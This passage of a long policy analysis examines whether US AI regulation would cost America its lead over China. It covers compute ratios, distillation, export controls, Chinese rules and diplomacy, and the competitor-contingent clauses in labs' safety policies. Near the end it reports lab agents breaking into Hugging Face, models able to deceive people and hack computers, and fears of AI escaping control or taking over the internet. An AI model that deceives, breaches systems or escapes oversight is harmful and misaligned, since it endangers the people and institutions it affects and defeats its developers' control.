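The last column is probably more accurate, because a lab can't overtake a model just by copying it, and a slower leader gives it less to copy. If so, halving US compute would shorten the US lead by about 1.6 months. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think, and that the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China.

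### How far to trust these figures

A doubling of compute may be worth more than 3.25 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post that otherwise plays down the risks of regulation, equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, or 3.6 to 7.2 months per doubling. At the top of that range, halving US compute could eliminate the entire public lead. The number of months per doubling also changes over time, because a given difference in capability represents fewer months when the frontier moves faster. Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed in April 2024.

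The effect of a restriction on the US lead also depends on what the labs use their compute for. According to Epoch AI's rough estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5 took about an eighth as many operations to train as xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month earlier. GPT-5 still scored slightly higher on the index, at 150 against 147. A cap on the size of training runs might therefore reduce the US lead less than the table suggests. But labs also need compute to test new ideas, so a cap on all their research compute could reduce it more.

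The calculation also assumes that the ratio stays constant after the restriction's initial effect. If US compute were cut in half but then grew as fast as China's, the ratio would fall only once. If a law froze US compute while China's doubled every year, the 16-fold advantage would be gone in four years. The national ratio doesn't measure any one lab's lead, either. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, points out that both countries spread their chips over many companies and that the lead depends on how much compute goes into a single project. China could narrow the gap by pooling its chips.

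The distillation estimate is the weakest of the figures. The institute based it partly on experiments that the Chinese company DeepSeek published with its R1 model, and ChinaTalk admits that such evidence is scarce. In one DeepSeek experiment, training a small model on 800,000 examples from a stronger one raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This shows that distillation works, but not how many months it saves a company trying to match frontier models.

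*China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, gives another argument for a large effect. Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025, and the institute thinks repeated copying explains such a steady lag better than independent invention does. However, the lag would also stay steady without copying if compute grew at the same rate in both countries.

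Chinese efficiency, rather than distillation, could account for some of the missing months. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, judged that DeepSeek's innovations were real and that some were "genuinely new", according to Fortune (2025). ChinaTalk counters that labs with more compute can run more experiments and should find more such improvements, and that Chinese discoveries spread to US labs too. This is a good reason to doubt that China has a lasting advantage in efficiency, but it doesn't establish how much of the 6.5 months is due to distillation.

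### The price of each restriction

With all those reservations, the figures are good enough to show that some restrictions cost vastly more than others.

| Restriction | Approximate cost to the US lead |
|---|---|
| **Safety tests that add 1–2% to training costs** | 3 days or less |
| **A 10% cut in compute** | 1 to 2 weeks |
| **A 50% cut in compute** | 1.6 to 3.25 months |
| **A six-month delay before each release** | Little or none |
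| **A one-year ban on using AI to speed up AI research** | 4.5 months |
| **A six-month halt to all development** | Up to 6 months |

Astral Codex Ten estimates that safety tests and related requirements would add 1–2% to the cost of training a frontier model. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, have budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year, so the estimate allows a large company $25 million for similar work. That is at most 0.1% of the cost of training GPT-6, which it expected to be at least $25 billion. People at AI labs said that complexity, staff time and delay would matter more, and suggested 1%. Third-party audits and chips that report their location might add another 1%. A 2% increase would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to 9.8-fold, a loss of about three days if compute doubles every 3.25 months.

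If training costs a tenth of what the blog assumed, the $25 million is 1% of the cost instead of 0.1%, which is still small. Opponents of regulation have a better argument when they say that rules accumulate. Suppose the $25 million estimate is also ten times too low, and Congress passes ten such rules, each adding 10% to costs. Training would then cost 2.6 times as much, and the United States would lose about four and a half months of its lead. That possibility is a reason to track the total cost of the rules, but it doesn't support the claim that the first rule would give China the lead.

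**Delayed release.** If US labs held each new model for six more months of testing, Chinese labs would have to wait six more months to copy it. ChinaTalk argues that this would leave the gap in actual capabilities about where it was and might even widen it, since US labs would keep developing at full speed. The gap between publicly released models could shrink at first, and US labs would lose sales, though not necessarily to Chinese companies. A delay protects the public from a dangerous product but does much less about an AI system that escapes control inside the lab.

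**Limits on automated research.** METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If these figures are right, a ban on using AI in this research would reduce the pace from 1.9 to about 1.2 times the earlier rate, so a year's work would achieve what now takes seven and a half months. Both figures are very uncertain, and METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

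The rival-conduct argument has real force against a full halt. If US labs stopped and Chinese labs kept up their present pace, the Chinese labs would match the best public US model in about seven months. They would probably slow down without new American models to learn from. By the Institute for Progress' figures, their own compute would have taken them only to where US labs were 13 months earlier, so 13 months is a reasonable upper estimate of the time they would need to catch up. A six-month halt would therefore shrink the lead without necessarily ending it, and the United States would still have far more compute when it started again. An open-ended halt by the United States alone would lose the lead.

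Speaker Johnson had a point about a moratorium if he meant a long one that bound only American companies, but hardly anyone wants that. Astral Codex Ten notes that even Pause AI, the most radical group it discusses, mainly asks for a pause under an international treaty that China would also sign.

### The lead depends on export controls too

A government that restricts its own labs can offset the delay by slowing its rival's labs. The United States has limited sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and the US and Dutch governments have kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States now makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, largely because of these controls.

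The usable advantage is 16-fold rather than 50-fold because China gets many of its chips from America. By the end of 2027, American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power. Chinese companies buy some of them legally, including more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the export limits, and smugglers bring in others. Renting is the biggest channel. In 2025, for example, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data for a model they planned to train on about 300 rented servers.

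These leaks would shorten the US lead far more than safety tests would. Astral Codex Ten cites an Institute for Progress projection that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only 10 times as much with it. If those ratios held long enough to apply to the whole stock of chips, smuggling would shorten the lead by more than five months. Unrestricted sales could cut the ratio to about 2, shortening the lead by another seven and a half months.

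On 19 November 2026 the US government began to require licenses for overseas data centers that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model that month. The release could slip into 2027, partly because of the rule and partly because American labs have made distillation harder, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai's rival Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major models, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing. These reports come from anonymous insiders, but they fit the view that Chinese progress depends heavily on American technology.

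It is not yet clear that the effect of US chip curbs will last. The curbs also give China a stronger reason to build its own chips, as The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026) notes, and Alibaba says it is already training its next models on chips it designed. Paul Triolo, a consultant, calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs, in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

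An advocate of unilateral restraint can't count in full both the longer lead from blocking distillation and the smaller loss from Chinese labs slowing down when American labs do. Anthropic says its new defenses have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defenses hold, the US lead should grow towards 13 months. But Chinese labs that no longer copy American models also won't slow down when there are fewer to copy. Premise 2 then becomes truer, and a slowdown shortens the lead by the full 3.25 months per halving instead of 1.6.

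### Why critics think the lead is more fragile

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which performed near the frontier and cost 40% less. Many people reacted as Axios did in its headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot denied that it had relied on distillation and credited changes to the model's architecture. If that is true, slowing American development would slow China less than ChinaTalk expects.

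The alarm was premature, since by late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the gap could grow to nine months, from between three and six. Part of the change came from a revision of the index, and labs release models at irregular intervals, so one good month for either side proves little. Estimates of the lead that can go from nothing in July to nine months in November are a poor basis for a policy that would use up most of it.

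According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models and said that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to "truly surpass" the leader. A Chinese lab that stopped distilling might fall further behind at first but become a more dangerous rival later.

The most serious objection is that AI-assisted research could soon turn a small lead into a large one. METR's findings make this much less hypothetical than it was a year ago. If US labs kept up Anthropic's 1.9-fold pace for a year while Chinese labs stayed at the old pace, a seven-month lead, measured in progress at the old pace, would grow to about 18 months. If instead the United States banned automated research and fell back to 1.2 times the old pace while China reached 1.9, the same lead would disappear in about ten months.

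The second scenario is the strongest argument against restricting this particular kind of work, but Chinese labs would need models as capable as the ones Anthropic uses internally and enough chips to run them. They can't copy Anthropic's models because Anthropic hasn't released them. It is also uncertain whether the acceleration will continue. METR found no major obstacle that would stop it in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant.

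Compounding also makes the order in which countries reach fully automated research more important than the number of months between them. By the figures above, the United States would still be ahead after a three-day delay or a 10% cut in compute, and probably after a 50% cut, but it might not be after a year-long halt. The objection is therefore strong against large restrictions imposed close to full automation, when the risk of losing control may also be greatest. It gives little support to Sacks' claim that every month counts equally.

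In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic argues for a much bigger lead. It says that tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that an advantage in compute "compounds into algorithmic advantage". It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also warns that in a close race companies would skip safety measures and governments would hesitate to regulate, much as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

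Anthropic has an interest in the measures it recommends, because they would hurt Chinese labs that compete with it for customers and copy its products. But its claim that those labs are short of chips matches what Moonshot insiders have told reporters, and Anthropic may be giving up 5–7% of its revenue to block distillers. Its prediction of a 12-to-24-month lead deserves more caution because it assumes that the government will close the loopholes and that China will find no others. Allen thought in 2025 that a lead of more than a year or two was unrealistic even with extremely aggressive controls, so Anthropic's best case is close to the longest lead he considered realistic.

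Even a lead of that size might not settle the argument, because premise 3 refers to a lead that *matters* and its defenders rarely say how large that is. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and getting no clear answer. Amodei has stated an upper limit on the slowdown, saying that American companies can't slow down by more than their lead without letting unrestrained Chinese projects overtake them. That limit would still allow any restriction that delays American companies by days or weeks.

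Qian finds that people discussing the gap often turn to other Chinese strengths. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. It also trains many talented researchers, yet of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. China may be better at using AI in factories and weapons, and a slowdown at the frontier would make that strength matter more. But this argument concerns how quickly Americans adopt AI, which safety tests on the most advanced models would hardly affect.

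## What China has said and done about restraint

Premise 1 is that the rival will continue, and Americans who apply it to China usually treat it as obvious. It is almost certainly true if it means that Chinese labs will go on training more powerful models, but false if it means that Beijing leaves its AI companies unregulated. Specialists disagree about whether China is also racing to build superintelligence before the United States does.

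### The rules before and after release

China began to regulate AI seriously in 2021, starting with recommendation algorithms and then deepfakes. Its most important rules, on generative AI, came in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Sheehan (2026) writes in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that, before offering a model to the public, a company must register it with the government and ask it thousands of questions on "sensitive" subjects, from subversion of the state to age discrimination. At least 90% of the answers must be "correct", and the company must screen its training data in a similar way. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* that China's internet regulator has checked more than 700 models before release.

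Some duties continue after release. A company that discovers its model producing illegal content must stop the output, correct the model and report it to the authorities. Later rules require labels on AI-generated content and address psychological harm to users. Graylin mentions limits on addictive content and on chatbots that act as virtual girlfriends and boyfriends. He adds that Chinese labs are liable for harm they cause, which pushes them to police themselves. However, the review before release does not cover later changes to the model, according to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026).

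Sheehan, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses this history against the claim that regulation would make the United States fall behind. He argues that China has had the most burdensome AI rules in the world for four years and largely caught up in that time. The rules did hurt at first, as some companies waited several months for approval and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. In mid-2023 China's best models were already far behind and the gap looked likely to widen, but Chinese companies were soon releasing models that could compete with American ones.

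Sheehan mostly credits this to China's researchers and the engineering resources of companies such as Alibaba, and doesn't think regulation caused it. But he thinks the government regulated well. It issued narrow rules quickly, left many details to technical standards that companies helped write, and learned from years of meetings with developers. American proposals would require much less. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, for example, set up voluntary government testing of powerful models 30 days before release.

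### Whether the rules limit capability

The Chinese rules mainly restrict content and deployment. The 2023 regulation exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a lab can train the largest model its chips allow and use it internally without passing the test. The test also does not measure how dangerous a model is. A model could give the approved answer about Taiwan 90% of the time and still be able to break into a hospital's computers. Hajdari reports that many Chinese labs lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have focused on capability instead.

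Sheehan's history shows that a country can impose a heavy burden before release and still make rapid progress, but it doesn't show that China would hold back from a dangerous capability. It is therefore better evidence against premise 3, that a restriction would mean losing a lead that matters, than against premise 1.

Opponents of regulation can also fairly reply that a follower can absorb delays more easily than a leader. While Chinese companies waited for approval, American labs were working out what to build next, and Chinese labs could later copy some of it, whereas the United States has nobody to copy. Sheehan's own account suggests another difficulty. He says capital, talent and computing power matter far more than policy, so China might have caught up even if its rules did slow it down. But then a modest American rule is also unlikely to cause the United States to lose its lead, and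 Sheehan notes that these fundamentals have helped American companies regain some of their advantage over the past year.

Chinese regulation could still come to restrain frontier AI development. The government keeps a registry of models, and its regulator has tested them for several years, so it could add tests for dangerous capabilities to the same process. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* finds that fear of unemployment has risen sharply over the past two years among the public and, as far as anyone can tell, among senior officials. That fear gives Beijing a reason to control how companies replace workers with AI, whatever the United States does, but much less reason to limit training runs.

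### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The government's most prominent AI targets are for how widely people use the technology. Its AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Graylin sees this as the core of Chinese strategy, which he describes as getting "good enough AI" into as much of industry as possible. He thinks only one or two Chinese labs share the American view that AGI is worth betting everything on. Chan (2026) similarly finds in *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products.

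Some Chinese scholars think this suits the country. According to Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong thinks China is relatively weak at original breakthroughs but very good at scaling up and selling what already exists.

Graylin also says that American companies spend more than a trillion dollars a year on AI, while Chinese companies spend 50 to 80 billion. He sees no master plan behind the Chinese labs. The government hardly knew of DeepSeek before its models became famous in early 2025, and ten or twelve companies now work separately near the frontier. If the government were convinced that the first superintelligence would rule the world, it would probably have had them pool their chips in one national project.

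Alibaba's roadmap to superintelligence, however, is hard to reconcile with a purely practical strategy. On 27 November 2026 Xiao Lei, the board secretary of Zhipu, predicted that Chinese models would break through within 24 months and might overtake foreign ones, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】智譜(02513):中國大模型相對美國機會更多，於未來兩年突圍* (2026). Zhipu is a listed company and has an incentive to sound confident. By contrast, Egypt Independent reports that Justin Lin, while technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put China's chances of overtaking the American leaders at "below 20 percent" and called even that optimistic.

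Chinese elites are divided over AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* describes a group of advisers who want to accelerate AI to fix the country's economic troubles, and a growing number of academics, engineers and commentators who doubt them. This division does not show what Xi would decide if his advisers told him that superintelligence was a year away.

It is hardest to establish whether Chinese labs are unwilling to race or merely unable to. A lab short of chips will emphasize efficiency and useful products whatever its ambitions. Graylin's spending comparison has this problem, because Chinese companies can't freely buy the hardware on which American companies spend most of the money. If the shortage ended, some of the apparent restraint might end too. Graylin says that a Chinese food delivery company has already trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 50,000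 Huawei chips, and he places the model a few months behind the American frontier. The chip shortage may therefore limit Chinese labs less reliably than it seems to.

If China mainly wants useful AI in every factory, it will not pause at Washington's request. But it has less reason to race ahead during an American pause, and more reason to accept limits on the kinds of AI that its factories don't need.

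### Open weights and a rival institution

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. This fits poorly with the idea of a race to dominate the world, since a country seeking a decisive advantage would not normally give its best models to its rival. Graylin says the practice began with DeepSeek's founder, who believed in open source, and that the government at first reprimanded him for releasing such a good model. He says officials changed their minds when they saw how well the world received it.

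Open release also helps a company that is behind, because outsiders improve the model without pay and customers who distrust American suppliers get an alternative. Xiao expects Chinese companies to stay with open models as a way of gaining influence. But Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba have all kept some or all of their models closed, and a company that takes the lead may well stop releasing its models openly.

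Open weights make restraint harder. A government can order a company to withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded, and users can remove its safeguards. If the United States slowed down while Chinese labs continued to publish their weights, the new capabilities would also be available to every other country and to criminals. Supporters of open models, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, reply that openness lets outside researchers find flaws and build defenses. That may be true of software bugs, but it is less reassuring when a model can help people make weapons.

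Beijing has also built its own forum for international AI rules. On 17 July 2026 Xi presented the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai with 29 founding members. Hajdari notes that Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia joined but the United States, Britain and the European Union did not. Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and praised the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. The emphasis is on access to AI and a greater say for poorer countries. Hajdari sees no sign that Beijing wants to slow down.

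China has also supported international measures on AI safety that it did not write itself. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, the first international agreement on AI safety, in 2023, and later co-sponsored a United Nations resolution on the subject. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Sheehan wrote that safety had risen among Beijing's priorities but remained entangled with geopolitical competition, a description that also fits the diplomacy of 2026.

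### From Amodei's essay to Shenzhen

In his 12 September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei also asked Washington to deny China advanced chips. Two days later the Chinese commerce ministry replied that the essay showed once again that Washington wanted "technological hegemony". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, observes that the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted that cooperation with China would eventually be needed while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Another critic, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

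The Foreign Ministry was milder. According to Qi, its spokesperson called for open and inclusive AI development and warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Neither ministry offered to slow down if American companies did.

Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent nevertheless led the two governments' first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in the United States, as National Business Daily's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reported on 24 September. At the summit in Washington that ended on 25 September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another dialogue by November. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control", while Trump wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it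 is" and said that China wanted the same.

An incident channel could be useful without slowing AI development in either country. The consultant Paul Triolo suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought such limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He thought the United States was ahead, but China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

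Chinese hopes for the November dialogue were more ambitious. On 2 October *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out three aims after conversations with people close to the talks. None of the aims was to limit the pace of development. The two sides would agree on what counts as a serious risk; decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report; and bring more countries into the discussion.

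The leaders next met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had never done for another foreign leader, but the American rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies took effect on the day of their talks. The rule also required licenses for shipments of advanced chips to five countries, with an exemption for US-headquartered companies. China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures two days earlier, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. The Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue with Beijing, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

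Xi repeated in Shenzhen that humans must keep control of AI. The next day, Bessent announced that Xi and Trump had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. This would limit how both sides use the technology, but no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent also said the understanding would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

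It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had scheduled it for 27 November. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described it as upcoming in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). He proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. But HK01's *黃仁勳國會作供、美國警告在華營商風險* (2026), a long review of relations between the two countries published on 1 December, does not mention an AI dialogue, though it covers chips, tariffs and the leaders' next expected meeting, in Miami on 14 and 15 December. No result had become public by early December.

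Guo Shan, of the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that the chances of safety talks had probably shrunk. She blamed a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, saying it had exposed divisions in Washington and left Beijing unsure whom to talk to.

### The argument as seen from Beijing

A Chinese official who wanted to avoid restrictions could make the rival-conduct argument by quoting American officials. Trump refused in September to put "brakes" on AI, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that "there's no turning back on this", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). The leading American labs also have far more computing power than Chinese ones, so premise 1 looks at least as strong from Beijing as from Washington.

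Chinese officials then see the chip controls as a sign that no fair arrangement is available, which is premise 5. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial from the week before the Shenzhen meeting, accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. On 1 December the commerce ministry said that the limits on renting computing power were an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. These are official statements meant for the public, and they don't prove that Beijing would accept a slowdown if the controls disappeared. But the complaint has substance, because a proposed mutual slowdown is a worse offer for the country that is behind if it comes with measures to keep it there.

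The assurance game described earlier can show why this matters. In that game, each side gets 5 if both hold back, 3 if it continues alone, 1 if both continue and 0 if it holds back alone. Suppose China expects a joint slowdown to make its inferiority permanent, so that joint restraint is worth only 2 to it. China then does better by continuing whatever the United States does, getting 3 instead of 2 or 1 instead of 0. The United States expects this and continues as well. Both end up with 1, though both would have preferred joint restraint. An American official could truthfully say that China would not stop, but the reason would be the terms of the slowdown.

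Stafford and Trager modeled a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries in return for the laggard's restraint. Such a pact would address this problem by making joint restraint worth more than 3 to China, but Trump has said he does not want to share.

Defenders of export controls respond persuasively that the controls reduce how much Washington has to trust Beijing. As the figures on computing power showed, the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down if China could not get the chips to take advantage. The controls therefore make it safer for the United States to slow down, but they also make restraint less attractive to China. A government that intends to slow down alone should care more about the added safety, while one that wants an agreement has to offer China something to offset the weaker incentive.

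How Beijing would behave with more chips is also uncertain. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that Chinese policy has alternated between promoting growth and tightening control since 2017, depending on the economy and on how China judged its technological position. If Beijing relaxes its rules when it feels behind, export controls that keep China behind also give it a reason to regulate less. But more chips would give Chinese labs a better chance of reaching the frontier, and by the time Beijing felt secure enough to regulate them, it might be less willing to slow them down.

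## Developers that make their restraint depend on competitors

American AI companies also argue that their American rivals will not restrain themselves. Some have written a form of this argument into their published safety policies, so anyone can check what they promise and what would release them from those promises.

### What the safety policies promise

These policies name dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards the company will have in place before it trains or releases a model with those capabilities. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in 2023. That version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and it made no exception for what competitors were doing.

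Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company may relax its safeguards against a danger if a competitor develops or releases a model that poses the same danger without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises some safeguards whatever others do. It also recommends stricter ones that it thinks the whole industry needs, but does not commit to meeting that standard alone.

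| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **What allows weaker safeguards** | OpenAI rigorously confirms that a competitor has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Anthropic finds that the risk from AI is high across the industry, and argues that its own models add relatively little |
| **Who decides** | The company's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. The board and an independent trust must also approve if the comparison with competitors plays a major role |
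| **What the public learns** | OpenAI must announce the change and share evidence that its safeguards are still stronger than the competitor's | Anthropic must publish the comparison in a risk report, but may redact parts of it |

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described some of its measures as recommendations to the whole industry, and said that Google's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not define "similar", left the decision to the company's governance bodies, and did not specifically require Google to announce that it had weakened a safeguard for this reason.

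OpenAI's exception has the tightest conditions. To use it, OpenAI has to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the careless competitor's, and judge that weakening them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. But its safety group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough, and the three conditions don't apply to that decision. A competitor's carelessness could therefore lower OpenAI's standard without OpenAI announcing it.

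The reasoning behind these clauses works better for some dangers than for others. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one capable model without safeguards, so once one is freely available, a second may add little danger. But a competitor's recklessness does not justify a developer's own when the danger is that an AI system escapes its developer's control, because each poorly controlled system adds its own chance of disaster. If a competitor's system has a 10% chance of escaping, a second system with the same risk raises the chance that at least one escapes to 19%, assuming the two risks are independent.

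### When Anthropic would have to wait

Anthropic's policy also promises delays that depend on competitors in the opposite direction. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, defined as those that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost or that roughly double the pace of AI progress. METR puts Anthropic's recent pace at 1.9 times its earlier one, so meeting the second condition is no longer a remote possibility.

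Anthropic promises to delay such a model until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. If it has strong evidence that *all* the developers of such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe, it also promises to match its competitors' safety, with delays if necessary.

Anthropic's conditions for holding back don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Amodei said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic will therefore seldom have clear evidence of being far ahead, and a single careless competitor releases it from its promise to match the others. In the assurance game described earlier, a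 company should hold back once it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will, which is a much lower bar than "strong evidence" about every competitor.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April, after readers found the wording unclear, that it can still pause when it isn't required to. But competitors can't rely on an optional pause, so the option does less than a promise would to encourage them to show restraint in return.

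Anthropic defends the change by saying that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. It argues that the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that in June Anthropic offered to slow down only if every competitor did the same, and calls the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept".

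A lone pause would achieve less than a joint one. In the three-lab model described earlier, one lab's slowdown achieved about 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. But that is still a reduction, so the stronger claim that a lone pause makes things worse depends on how much good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier. Anthropic also concedes in the July policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up a firm commitment because of what competitors might do later.

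The best defense of Anthropic is that a promise it would break under pressure was never worth much, and that publishing the conditions in advance is more honest. But other people had relied on the promise. GovAI notes that policies of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### The staff letter and the September essay

Employees of the leading AI labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down AI development if that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed it. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later,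 including one from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The signatories asked for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown. That fits a collective-action constraint, since a company that wants to slow down together with its competitors first needs a way to check on them. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI itself endorsed the effort and said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

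OpenAI adopted some restraints without waiting for an agreement with anyone. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By the middle of August, OpenAI had interrupted one kind of training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run of another kind, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

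In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called for an immediate slowdown. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behavior from the weaker models of the time. Current models can deceive people and break into computers, so researchers can now study such behavior directly. AI was also helping to build its own successors, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

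He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each lab with the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies would seek agreements with China and other authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

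Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said it had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to let in evaluators with employee-level access. Elon Musk, who heads xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

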